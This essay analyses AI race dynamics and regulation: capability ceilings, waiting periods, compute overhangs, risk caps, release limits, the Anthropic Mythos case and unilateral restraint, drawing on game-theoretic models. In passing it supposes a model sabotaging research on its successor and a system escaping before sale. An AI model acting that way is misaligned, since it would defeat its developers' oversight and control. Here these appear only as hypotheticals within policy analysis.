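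There is little evidence on how much hostility the controls have caused. Amodei understood that an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in talks about AI safety. But the two governments were already rivals, so the lack of interest could have come from the controls or from the rivalry that led to them. Amodei thought truly compelling evidence of a danger to both countries might persuade them to cooperate, and that even without it, agreements might make AI perhaps 10 percent safer.

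## Capability ceilings and waiting periods

A ceiling on capability closes leads because the leader has to stop there while other companies can still catch up. Limits on speed close leads more gradually. Both are easier to maintain if companies would rather slow down together than race, and a recent model shows when they would prefer this.

### A safety line that moves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit, here called Alder and Birch, would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Meanwhile, safety research raises a safety line at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed and which neither company can influence.

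There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the line. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur, can rise with the distance above the line, but keeping it constant makes the arithmetic simpler.

At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Suppose α is 40 percent a year and β is 20 percent. If both companies race, their profits grow by the difference, 20 percent a year. If g is 0.5 and both move up with the safety line, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the companies discount future profits at a rate r of 25 percent a year. If they start level on the line, each company's future profits are worth this many times its current yearly profit:

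both pace: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7

both race: 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + hazard)

| Hazard (per year) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

Racing and pacing are worth the same to both companies when the hazard is 0.10. At a hazard of 0.05, both prefer racing, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down, and at 0.15 both prefer pacing. In general, the break-even hazard is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profit each company gives up when they slow down together.

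Neither company can choose for both, so this comparison can't be used to predict what they will do. Suppose Alder is on the safety line, slightly ahead of Birch, and Birch will race whatever Alder does. If Alder slows to the speed of the line, it avoids the hazard until Birch catches up. But Alder's own progress then adds 20 percent a year to its profit instead of 40, while Birch's progress still takes away 20. Alder therefore loses 20 percentage points of growth, compared with 10 if Birch had slowed down too. Slowing down alone is better for Alder only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 0.20.

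Between 0.10 and 0.20, the companies are in a stag hunt, where each does whatever it expects the other to do. Even a small loss can keep them racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races loses only about 1.5 percent of its value, but that is enough to make it race.

A ceiling at the safety line would therefore have a different effect in each range. Below 0.10, it restrains the companies without reducing the pressure. Between 0.10 and 0.20, it can reduce the pressure. If each company expects the other to obey the rule, but to race after seeing a violation, neither gains by breaking the rule. Above 0.20, companies that both start at the safety line can stay there without a rule.

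#### Starting too late

Pausing does not remove the danger from systems whose capabilities have already outpaced safety research. If the hazard is 0.15, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two equally advanced companies prefer to wait for safety research to catch up only if this would take less than about 15 months. Otherwise they prefer to keep racing, because waiting means giving up growth while the danger continues. Companies might therefore resist a ceiling that they would have kept to earlier.

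Faster safety research makes pacing easier to maintain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two thresholds fall from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.05 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, companies could settle into either racing or pacing before the rise, but racing would no longer be stable after it, because each company gives up less by moving at the speed of safety research.

In the model, both companies can see the line and agree on where it is. Real companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a company that thinks the line is higher will want to keep going. The companies in the model also ignore harm to everyone else, so the public may want them to slow down at a lower level of hazard than they would choose themselves.

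It is hard to tell which range real companies think they are in. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because AI has great benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If he says yes, the obstacle is what rivals will do, and a rule that bound them could remove it. If he says no, a rule would have to stop companies from doing something they all wanted to do.

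### Racing up to a ceiling

Suppose that $100 million of the $400 million Alder expected to gain by skipping a month of tests would come from winning customers for its current system, and the other $300 million from being a month closer to a far more capable one. A permanent ceiling just above the current system would remove the $300 million. Alder would then do the tests, because they are worth $200 million to it and skipping them would gain it only $100 million.

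If Alder expected the ceiling to rise next year, much of the $300 million would remain, and Alder would want its stronger system designed and its chips ready the day the limit changed. If the ceiling were far above today's systems, companies might be able to win most of the prize without exceeding it, and they would race to reach it as they race now. So a ceiling reduces the pressure most when it is close to today's systems, applies to everyone, and is likely to last.

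OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the system. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) and other tests.

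The proposal would forbid developers from crossing a threshold without passing the safety test. It would not restrict buying more chips, running more copies, or quickly releasing a system below the threshold. Developers would still have reasons to race to each threshold, and the first to pass the test could continue while its rivals waited. This would reward safety work if the test were hard to pass without it. If the test were easy to game, companies would have as much reason to rush as before, and a new reason to pressure whoever judged the results.

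Altman's post announcing the proposal, which NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, says the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Companies would then expect each ceiling to rise eventually, so the reward for building systems above it would keep some of its value. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea", and it does not yet include numbers or specify who would enforce the limits.

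OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting speed directly, through an agreement that capability at the frontier would grow by no more than a certain rate per year. Such a limit moves like Fudenberg and Koh's safety line, so a company that has reached it can't get further ahead by hurrying. Setting the rate is difficult. According to TheZvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI researcher Boaz Barak thinks that keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, but does not know a good way to set or implement one.

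### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company could still sell the new model immediately, and its researchers could keep working on the next one with older models.

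Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that there will be six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

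Suppose Alder Two makes research 1.5 times as fast as Alder One does. In a 14-day wait, researchers using Alder One do work that would take a little over nine days with Alder Two, so they lose just under five days. In a 90-day wait, they lose 30 days. A wait slows research more when the new model is a greater improvement.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay, which come from very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

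| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

#### What a wait does to testing

A waiting period restricts the use of new models, but it also removes a reason to cut some tests short, because developers can finish them during the wait. Suppose Alder needs 60 days to check whether Alder Two would sabotage research if it worked on Alder Three. Without a rule, those checks delay the research. If Alder must wait 90 days before using the model for this work, it can finish the checks in that time and would gain nothing by skipping them.

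Waiting periods don't give the same benefit to tests before public release, because customers can have the model immediately. The pressure to release may even rise slightly, since a company that can't yet use its new model for capability research has fewer other uses for it and loses more by holding it back from customers. The AI Futures Project regards early public release as an advantage of waiting periods, because society would see a model before it helped to build its successor. But the public might also receive a less thoroughly tested model.

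A waiting period's effect on the race depends on which models have to wait. Suppose Alder finishes a record-breaking model on June 1 and Birch finishes an equally capable one on August 1. If both must wait 90 days, Alder can start using its model for research on August 30 and Birch on October 30, so Alder keeps its two-month lead. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, Birch can start on August 1, before Alder. Finishing first would then be worth much less for research, which would reduce the pressure to race but also erase Alder's lead. Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a law with the same wording would depend heavily on how the frontier was defined.

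Enforcement also requires someone to separate capability research from safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. A company could also try to get around a law by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater".

#### Stopping at a threshold or capping research compute

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. Lifland disagrees and favors caps on the compute that companies use for AI research.

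The disagreement over compute caps and safety thresholds is partly about who has to make difficult judgments. An auditor checking a compute cap has to find out what the chips are doing, while an agency enforcing a safety threshold has to decide whether a system no one has used before is safe enough. The agency has to do this while a company with billions of dollars at stake argues that the system is safe. The AI Futures Project warned in August that companies would put pressure on such assessments, and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

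A threshold does let a company move faster when it becomes safer. Under a fixed cap on research compute, Alder gets the same allowance however careful it is, so it has no reason from the cap to choose a slower but safer design. The AI Futures Project accepted this argument too, and then considered a well-run system based on risk assessments ideal. But Lifland's post links to a later post from the group, whose title says that such a system is not the right way to pace AI "right now".

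### A slowdown that lasts a decade

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a much longer slowdown. In its scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly under a deal the two governments could verify.

The plan forbids rapid bursts of progress driven by AI that does AI research. It also requires companies to publish what happens in data centers that train frontier models, including their designs and training methods, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, add that development would pause in the mid-2030s, at the level of AI that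 outperforms top human experts. Countries would limit growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits.

Companies would still have a lot to compete for below this ceiling, since the scenario's economy grows by about 85 percent in a single year in the early 2030s. If research were secret, they would have strong reasons to reach the ceiling first. The publication rule weakens those reasons, as immediate publication does in Gan's racing model. Plan A is therefore the proposal here most likely to reduce the pressure to deploy unsafe systems, though companies could still compete for customers and compute permits.

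The plan also depends on two rival governments agreeing to far more than a waiting period. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

A permanent ban would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want to outlaw superintelligence. If companies believed such a ban would last, it would remove the incentive to reach superintelligence, but not the incentive to be first with the best AI system the law allows.

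### The overhang argument

One objection to all these limits is that companies may keep buying chips and finding better methods while a limit holds. When it ends, they can use everything at once and move faster than they would have without the limit. This stock of unused compute or know-how is called an overhang.

Gan's racing model, in which a company's compute doubles every six months, can show how large the effect might be. Suppose a company stops capability research for the first 12 months, then resumes it with the usual half of its compute.

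1. The company now has four times as much compute as when it stopped.

2. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research at each level of capability starts out twice as fast.

3. Takeoff now lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The company finishes about 23 months after the pause began, so a 12-month pause has delayed the end by only about five months.

Growing compute also weakens limits that never stop research completely. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end of takeoff from 18 months to only 22.1 months. Half the compute gives about 71 percent of the speed, which on its own would stretch takeoff to about 25 months. But a slower company reaches each stage later, when it has more chips, and this shortens the delay by more than three months.

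An overhang can also concentrate the pressure on the day a limit ends. If Alder and Birch both know the date, each has a reason to stockpile chips and prepare training runs. A company that then stops for a month of tests could fall behind while its competitors move faster than ever.

#### Replies to the argument

A limit can be lifted in stages. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates that a company that starts a year late can match its original month-by-month progress with an eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half. A rule that held capability research to that share after the pause would preserve the full 12-month delay and free the other three-eighths for safety research or customers. The overhang would then be useful rather than dangerous, but only while the rule held.

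Even a pause that ends suddenly may leave people much safer than no pause. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company pauses for 12 months early in takeoff, moves its capability compute into safety research, and then resumes with its usual research share. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 20 percent. If the company instead pauses at the start and then follows its original path a year late, the chance falls to 15 percent. The overhang therefore removes only a small part of the benefit, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and its lessons still apply to stronger systems.

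Companies might also buy fewer chips if a limit made stronger AI less profitable. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, so this effect is left out. The drop in purchases would probably be larger under a ceiling that investors expected to last a decade than under a one-year pause.

The AI Futures Project describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore proposes destroying compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down, for example through kill switches that the rival country controls. A country that left the agreement would lose the extra chips that might have made leaving worthwhile. But destroying chips would not erase published research, so some of the overhang in know-how would remain.

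The group considers this less important for rules within one country, which it expects to be short-lived anyway. Those rules can still leave an overhang inside companies. If Alder must use 70 percent of its chips to serve customers, for example, it could move them back to research soon after the rule ends. A waiting period leaves a smaller overhang, because the company can use each new model after a few months.

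### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

A government could also cap risk directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company might be limited to creating a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company could then move faster by becoming safer, so companies would compete partly on safety instead of speed. But they would also have a reason to use their whole allowance. If three companies each created a 1 percent risk every month, the total risk over a year would be about 31 percent. Because the cap applies to each company separately, the total could also rise as more companies joined.

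A government that slows its own companies also has to worry about how soon a rival could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep risk below a monthly ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The ceiling in Gan's example is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

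Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.

2. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The work would take at least 17.2 months.

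3. The government has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay. It therefore can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

Step 3 sets a minimum for any policy, but it leaves no compute for developing the system. Gan therefore also tests a policy that includes both safety research and development. The company uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months. It then follows its original development path, using an eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario.

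Customers would get nothing for those 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the government could be confident that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company could spend only 7.5 months on safety research alone, and customers would lose as little as 4.1 percent.

Gan had no measurements of this productivity and so chose the figure to match an AI Futures Project example in which regulation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the real figure is below 57 percent of Gan's, the government will have to break one of its promises, either by allowing more risk or by letting the foreign rival catch up. A company that expected the government to raise the risk ceiling as the deadline approached would have a reason to prepare to speed up, as it would before any other temporary limit ended.

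Rules that fix dates or shares of compute leave the gain in safety uncertain. A 12-month pause, for example, sets the length of the delay, but nobody knows how much safer the systems will be when it ends. A risk ceiling sets the permitted danger and leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Fixed rules are therefore easier to promise when a rival is close behind, while risk ceilings are more attractive when a government has plenty of time.

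#### Early or late

Researchers also disagree about when to use a limited amount of delay. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in takeoff, when systems are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an earlier pause is better because a late one means living longer with a dangerous system when there is little development left to make safer. In that scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of delay does more harm than good after about month 16 of the 18.

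Gan also tried assumptions that favor waiting. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to start a 12-month pause was still the beginning. If early knowledge also lost half its value as systems became more capable, the best time moved to about month 9. Starting then lowered the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at the beginning, so a government that paused right away would lose little even under those assumptions.

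## Limits on release and hidden capability

A company can hold a model back from customers for months while its own staff use it every day. If only release were limited, Alder could still train Alder One, use it to help develop Alder Two, and run as many copies of it as its chips could support.

### Less reason to sell early, as much reason to race

Suppose, as before, that skipping a month of tests on Alder One would gain Alder $100 million from customers and $300 million from being a month closer to a far more capable system. The tests are worth $200 million to Alder. A new law then bars all companies from releasing a model this capable before September.

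Alder can't sell anything until then, so skipping the tests no longer gains it the $100 million from winning customers. But it can still gain the $300 million by using Alder One for research immediately. Even if internal use would cause all of the $200 million in losses that the tests prevent, Alder does better by starting before the tests are done. It can finish them over the summer and give customers a tested model in September. By then, Alder's researchers will have been using the model since June, when it was still untested.

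A release limit can also speed up research by freeing chips. In Gan's racing model, companies use 45 percent of their compute to serve customers. Gan's figures imply that moving all of it into capability research would shorten takeoff from 18 months to 14.6 and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. A real limit would free fewer chips, because companies would keep selling their older models. They would also have less revenue to spend on new chips, an effect the model leaves out.

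The remaining pressure depends on how much a new model helps its developer's own researchers. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Tech Trenches, METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speedup. Most of this came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, and METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. If the estimate is roughly right, a model can be very valuable to its developer before it has any customers.

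Amodei's proposed law would cover this gap. In passages Lifland quotes, Amodei says he wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants the government to be able to block internal use as well as release. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputes over how to use it because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

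### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is a recent example of a company limiting release while continuing to use its models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic first had models of this class in February. On April 7 Anthropic announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Big Technology, *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*). In June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking, Anthropic made models of the Mythos class generally available, about four months after it first had them.

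Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi accepted this explanation. He argued that a false story would soon have backfired, because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many of the flaws and some of the world's largest technology and security companies were cooperating.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for holding Mythos back. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a chip shortage probably also influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their subscriptions with some outside agent software, and its head of Claude Code had said the company managed capacity carefully. Big Technology asks whether calling a model dangerous had become a way to advertise its power.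 If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone, or if the restriction was good publicity, it gave up less by holding Mythos back than it otherwise would have.

#### What the delay cost

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, and Amodei did not say how much revenue it lost.

Anthropic's lead seems to have been large in April. Anthropic reported that Mythos scored 77.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta released Muse Spark the day after the Mythos announcement, but customers could not buy it as an equally good substitute. R&D World reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that combines many tests, below the 53 of Anthropic's existing model, Claude Opus 4.6.

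OpenAI was preparing a large new model, nicknamed Spud, and planned to offer a separate cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. That limited release could be an example of Amodei's race to the top, but OpenAI may also have had the same worries about hacking or the same shortage of chips.

Anthropic says that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The restriction could therefore give defenders only a limited head start. Tech Trenches writes that, despite the restriction, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

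#### The November hold

On November 30 Anthropic announced a second restriction. It would make no new general releases of frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches describes the hold more narrowly, as covering some newer models. Anthropic set no end date and decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

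The hold came three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the company had new products to sell in the meantime. Google had also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It is too early to know whether Google or anyone else will use the hold to win Anthropic's customers.

Both restrictions left Anthropic free to use its models internally, apart from the 14-day wait before a new model can help with capability research. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent. Internal use can therefore grow very quickly in a year when a company is holding back releases, although the figures don't separate out Mythos's contribution to the increase.

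#### What one case can show

The Mythos case shows that competition does not always force a company to sell a model as soon as it can. Anthropic kept this very capable model off the general market for months and was still releasing frontier models and selling shares to the public in November.

But Anthropic chose this restriction itself, when it believed it was several months ahead. We therefore can't infer from this case what it would have done with an equally capable rival a week behind, or how a law that delayed every company would have changed the pressure. We also can't infer whether Anthropic was as careful about internal use as it was about release. We could find out by comparing the tests Anthropic ran before its staff started using Mythos with those it ran before the June release.

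### When secret racing pays

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each company can see how capable its rival is, so it can respond as soon as the rival speeds up. They also study a version in which capability stays hidden until a company deploys it. In that version, each advance becomes visible and starts to earn money or create danger only after a fixed lag.

Suppose Alder and Birch are both developing AI at half speed, the fastest pace at which safety research can keep up. Each plans to go to full speed if it sees the other do so, but each sees only what the other had eight months ago. If Alder secretly goes to full speed, Birch will stay at half speed for another eight months. By the time Birch notices, Alder will be ahead by four months of full-speed work. Birch can then go to full speed too, but it will not close the gap while Alder stays at full speed.

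In general, the secret lead is:

lead = lag × (1 − g)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed.

With the numbers from the earlier example, Alder's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both companies pace and by 20 percent if both race. While Alder races and Birch is still pacing, Alder's profits grow by 30 percent a year, because Birch's slower progress reduces that growth by 10 percentage points instead of 20. A longer lag before Birch starts racing extends this period of faster growth.

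Suppose the hazard above the safety line is 0.11 a year. Pacing together is then worth 6.7 times a company's current yearly profit. Secretly racing is worth 6.5 times that profit with a four-month lag, so Alder has no reason to do it, but 6.9 times with a 12-month lag, so Alder cheats. The next table uses the same numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

| Hazard (per year) | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
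|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | 4 months |
| 0.11 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 4 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

A few months of secrecy matter most when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. If the danger is great enough, they will pace even when they can't see each other's capabilities at all. Openness does not guarantee restraint, because in the hidden-capability model both companies racing is a stable outcome whatever the lag.

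A law that delayed release by six months could therefore make it harder for companies to slow down together, if they kept their new models secret until release. The law would not have this effect if companies had to report what each model could do as soon as they finished it. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos in April, about two months before general release, though about two months after the company first had models of that class. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also show that a company can reveal progress without releasing a model.

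#### Evaluators inside companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

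In practice, evaluators see less than this suggests. thezvi writes that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, the public version of METR's findings lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

Birch needs to know how capable Alder's hidden systems are, so an evaluator who checks only safety practices would not solve the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Alder would want to keep that secret for commercial reasons. As a compromise, the evaluator could confirm that Alder's systems are below an agreed level of capability without revealing how they work.

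The hidden-capability model also leaves out two effects of internal use. A system can escape or cause damage before its developer sells it, which would make racing in secret riskier for the company. But the same system can speed up research, which would make the company's secret lead grow faster. Without measuring both effects, we can't tell whether internal use makes cheating more attractive overall.

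### Whether rivals should know

Openness about capability can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations in their model of teams that trade safety for speed. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's.

Their formulas give these chances of a disaster for two teams:

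| What teams know | Capability from 0 to 3, enmity of 1 | Capability from 0 to 0.5, enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 15% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 67% |

In the first column, making capability public doubles the risk. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful because they expect to win, and weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams can see each other's capability, even a very strong team cuts safety if its rival is close behind. With a wide range of capabilities, two teams are more often close in capability than both weak.

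The second column shows an exception, where openness helps. The range of capabilities is so narrow that any team that can't see its rival's capability takes large risks. With openness, a leader that sees it is far enough ahead can take more precautions, and a less hostile rival is more willing to let it win.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead modeled two competing states, where better performance only improves a state's odds of winning. They call the strength of this effect "decisiveness". They found that public knowledge of capability is usually safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high.

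In the main example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness reduces the risk only when decisiveness is below 6. At 6, a state 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 65 percent of the time, and one 0.5 ahead wins about 95 percent. Openness reduces the risk below that level because luck has enough effect on who wins.

Luck changes behavior most among states that know they are equally capable. If the slightest advantage decides the race, each of them gains a great deal by cutting safety a little. If luck also matters, the same cut improves their odds much less, so they keep more of their precautions. States that don't know each other's capability change their behavior less, because they never knew that a small cut would be enough to win.

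The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that it is safest if nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, though companies that test their own models can hardly avoid knowing. Both also find that openness can do harm when rivals are hostile and a small advantage decides the race. It is unclear whether AI is such a race. Gan assumes that a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins only 55 percent of the time, which would make openness more likely to help. But if the first company to automate its research could quickly pull far ahead, a small lead might decide the race.

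#### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. Misled by secrecy and Soviet boasting, the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

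The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 supports the opposite conclusion. It showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States responded by giving priority to a repeatedly delayed satellite project. One American test failed in December, and the first successful American launch came in January 1958.

A rumor about a powerful AI system inside a rival's data center could have the same effect as the missile estimates, and a published test score could have the same effect as Sputnik. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases illustrate how the effects could work but don't show which is more common.

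Openness can also help companies respond when a rival speeds up, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies keep watching each other. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this out, because each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. Publishing capability is therefore most useful when companies are trying to keep to a shared limit. Without one, it may only lead close rivals to hurry.

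### Publishing the research itself

Rivals can use a company's published test scores to see how far behind they are and its published research to help them catch up. In Gan's racing model, companies slow to the best common pace if they all publish every capability finding immediately.

Suppose Alder does enough extra research to bring its own progress forward by a month. If it shares everything with two rivals, all three companies move forward by about ten days. Alder's chance of winning stays the same, because nobody has gained a lead. Its reward comes ten days sooner rather than a month sooner, which gives it a third of the benefit of arriving earlier. The extra danger to all three companies is also a third of what it would be if they all moved forward a month. Alder therefore weighs a third of the group's benefit against a third of the group's danger, which leads to the same decision as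 weighing all of both.

With Gan's numbers, the chance of catastrophe is then 6 percent, as it is under a common rule. Gan gives three reasons why real open releases fall short of this:

- They come late. If Alder publishes three months after making a discovery, it can have a three-month head start. With Gan's numbers, that raises its chance of beating two level rivals from 33 to about 38 percent, so part of the contest returns.

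- They are incomplete. A company can publish some findings and keep its best ones, which gives it a private reason to speed up again. The model assumes full publication and does not explain how to enforce it.

- They reach foreign rivals. Publishing only to domestic companies would avoid this, but someone would then have to keep the findings from leaking abroad.

Open publication can also conflict with the purpose of a release limit. Anthropic restricted Mythos to keep its hacking abilities away from attackers. If Anthropic had published everything it learned while building Mythos, other developers could have built similar systems sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Gan's model includes only the danger of losing control of AI during takeoff, so it leaves out this risk.

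Companies could instead share knowledge as part of a bargain. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader shares some of its technology with a trailing developer, which leaves the race in return. The leader has a reason to offer this only if it is far enough ahead in capability. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so their leads may be too short for such a deal.

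## One company's restraint and rules that bind all

A company that can't persuade its rivals to leave the race can still slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. How much this helps depends on how the rivals respond and how much of the danger comes from them.

### When only one company slows down

Gan tests this with the racing model. Three companies each start with half their compute in capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. One company, called Alder here, then commits to a smaller share, and the other two choose whatever share is best for them. The table compares this with a rule that holds all three to Alder's share.

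| Alder's share for capability research | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if only Alder is bound | Chance if all three are bound | Part of the common rule's benefit that Alder achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, Alder almost stops capability research, which reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule would. Only a third of the danger originally came from Alder. Gan's figures imply that the chance of catastrophe would have been 61 percent if its rivals had carried on as before, so their slowdown accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point reduction.

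Alder's restraint also lowers its own expected reward. Suppose again that each company has $10 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another $30 billion. Alder now finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from a third to about 1 percent. Under Gan's formulas, allowing for the chance of catastrophe, Alder's expected reward falls from $4.8 billion to $3.8 billion. Each rival's more than doubles, to about $10 billion.

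#### Whether the rivals slow down too

The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. Once Alder drops back, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half. With a $30 billion prize, arriving a month earlier now adds about $560 million to a rival's expected payoff, up from $500 million. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because its expected payoff has risen from $20 billion to $25 billion. The gain from hurrying falls from 2.5 to 2.25 percent of what it could lose, so the rival slows down.

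If the prize were only $5 billion, the rival would have little more to lose than before, but its gain from hurrying would rise from 0.71 to 0.75 percent, so it would speed up.

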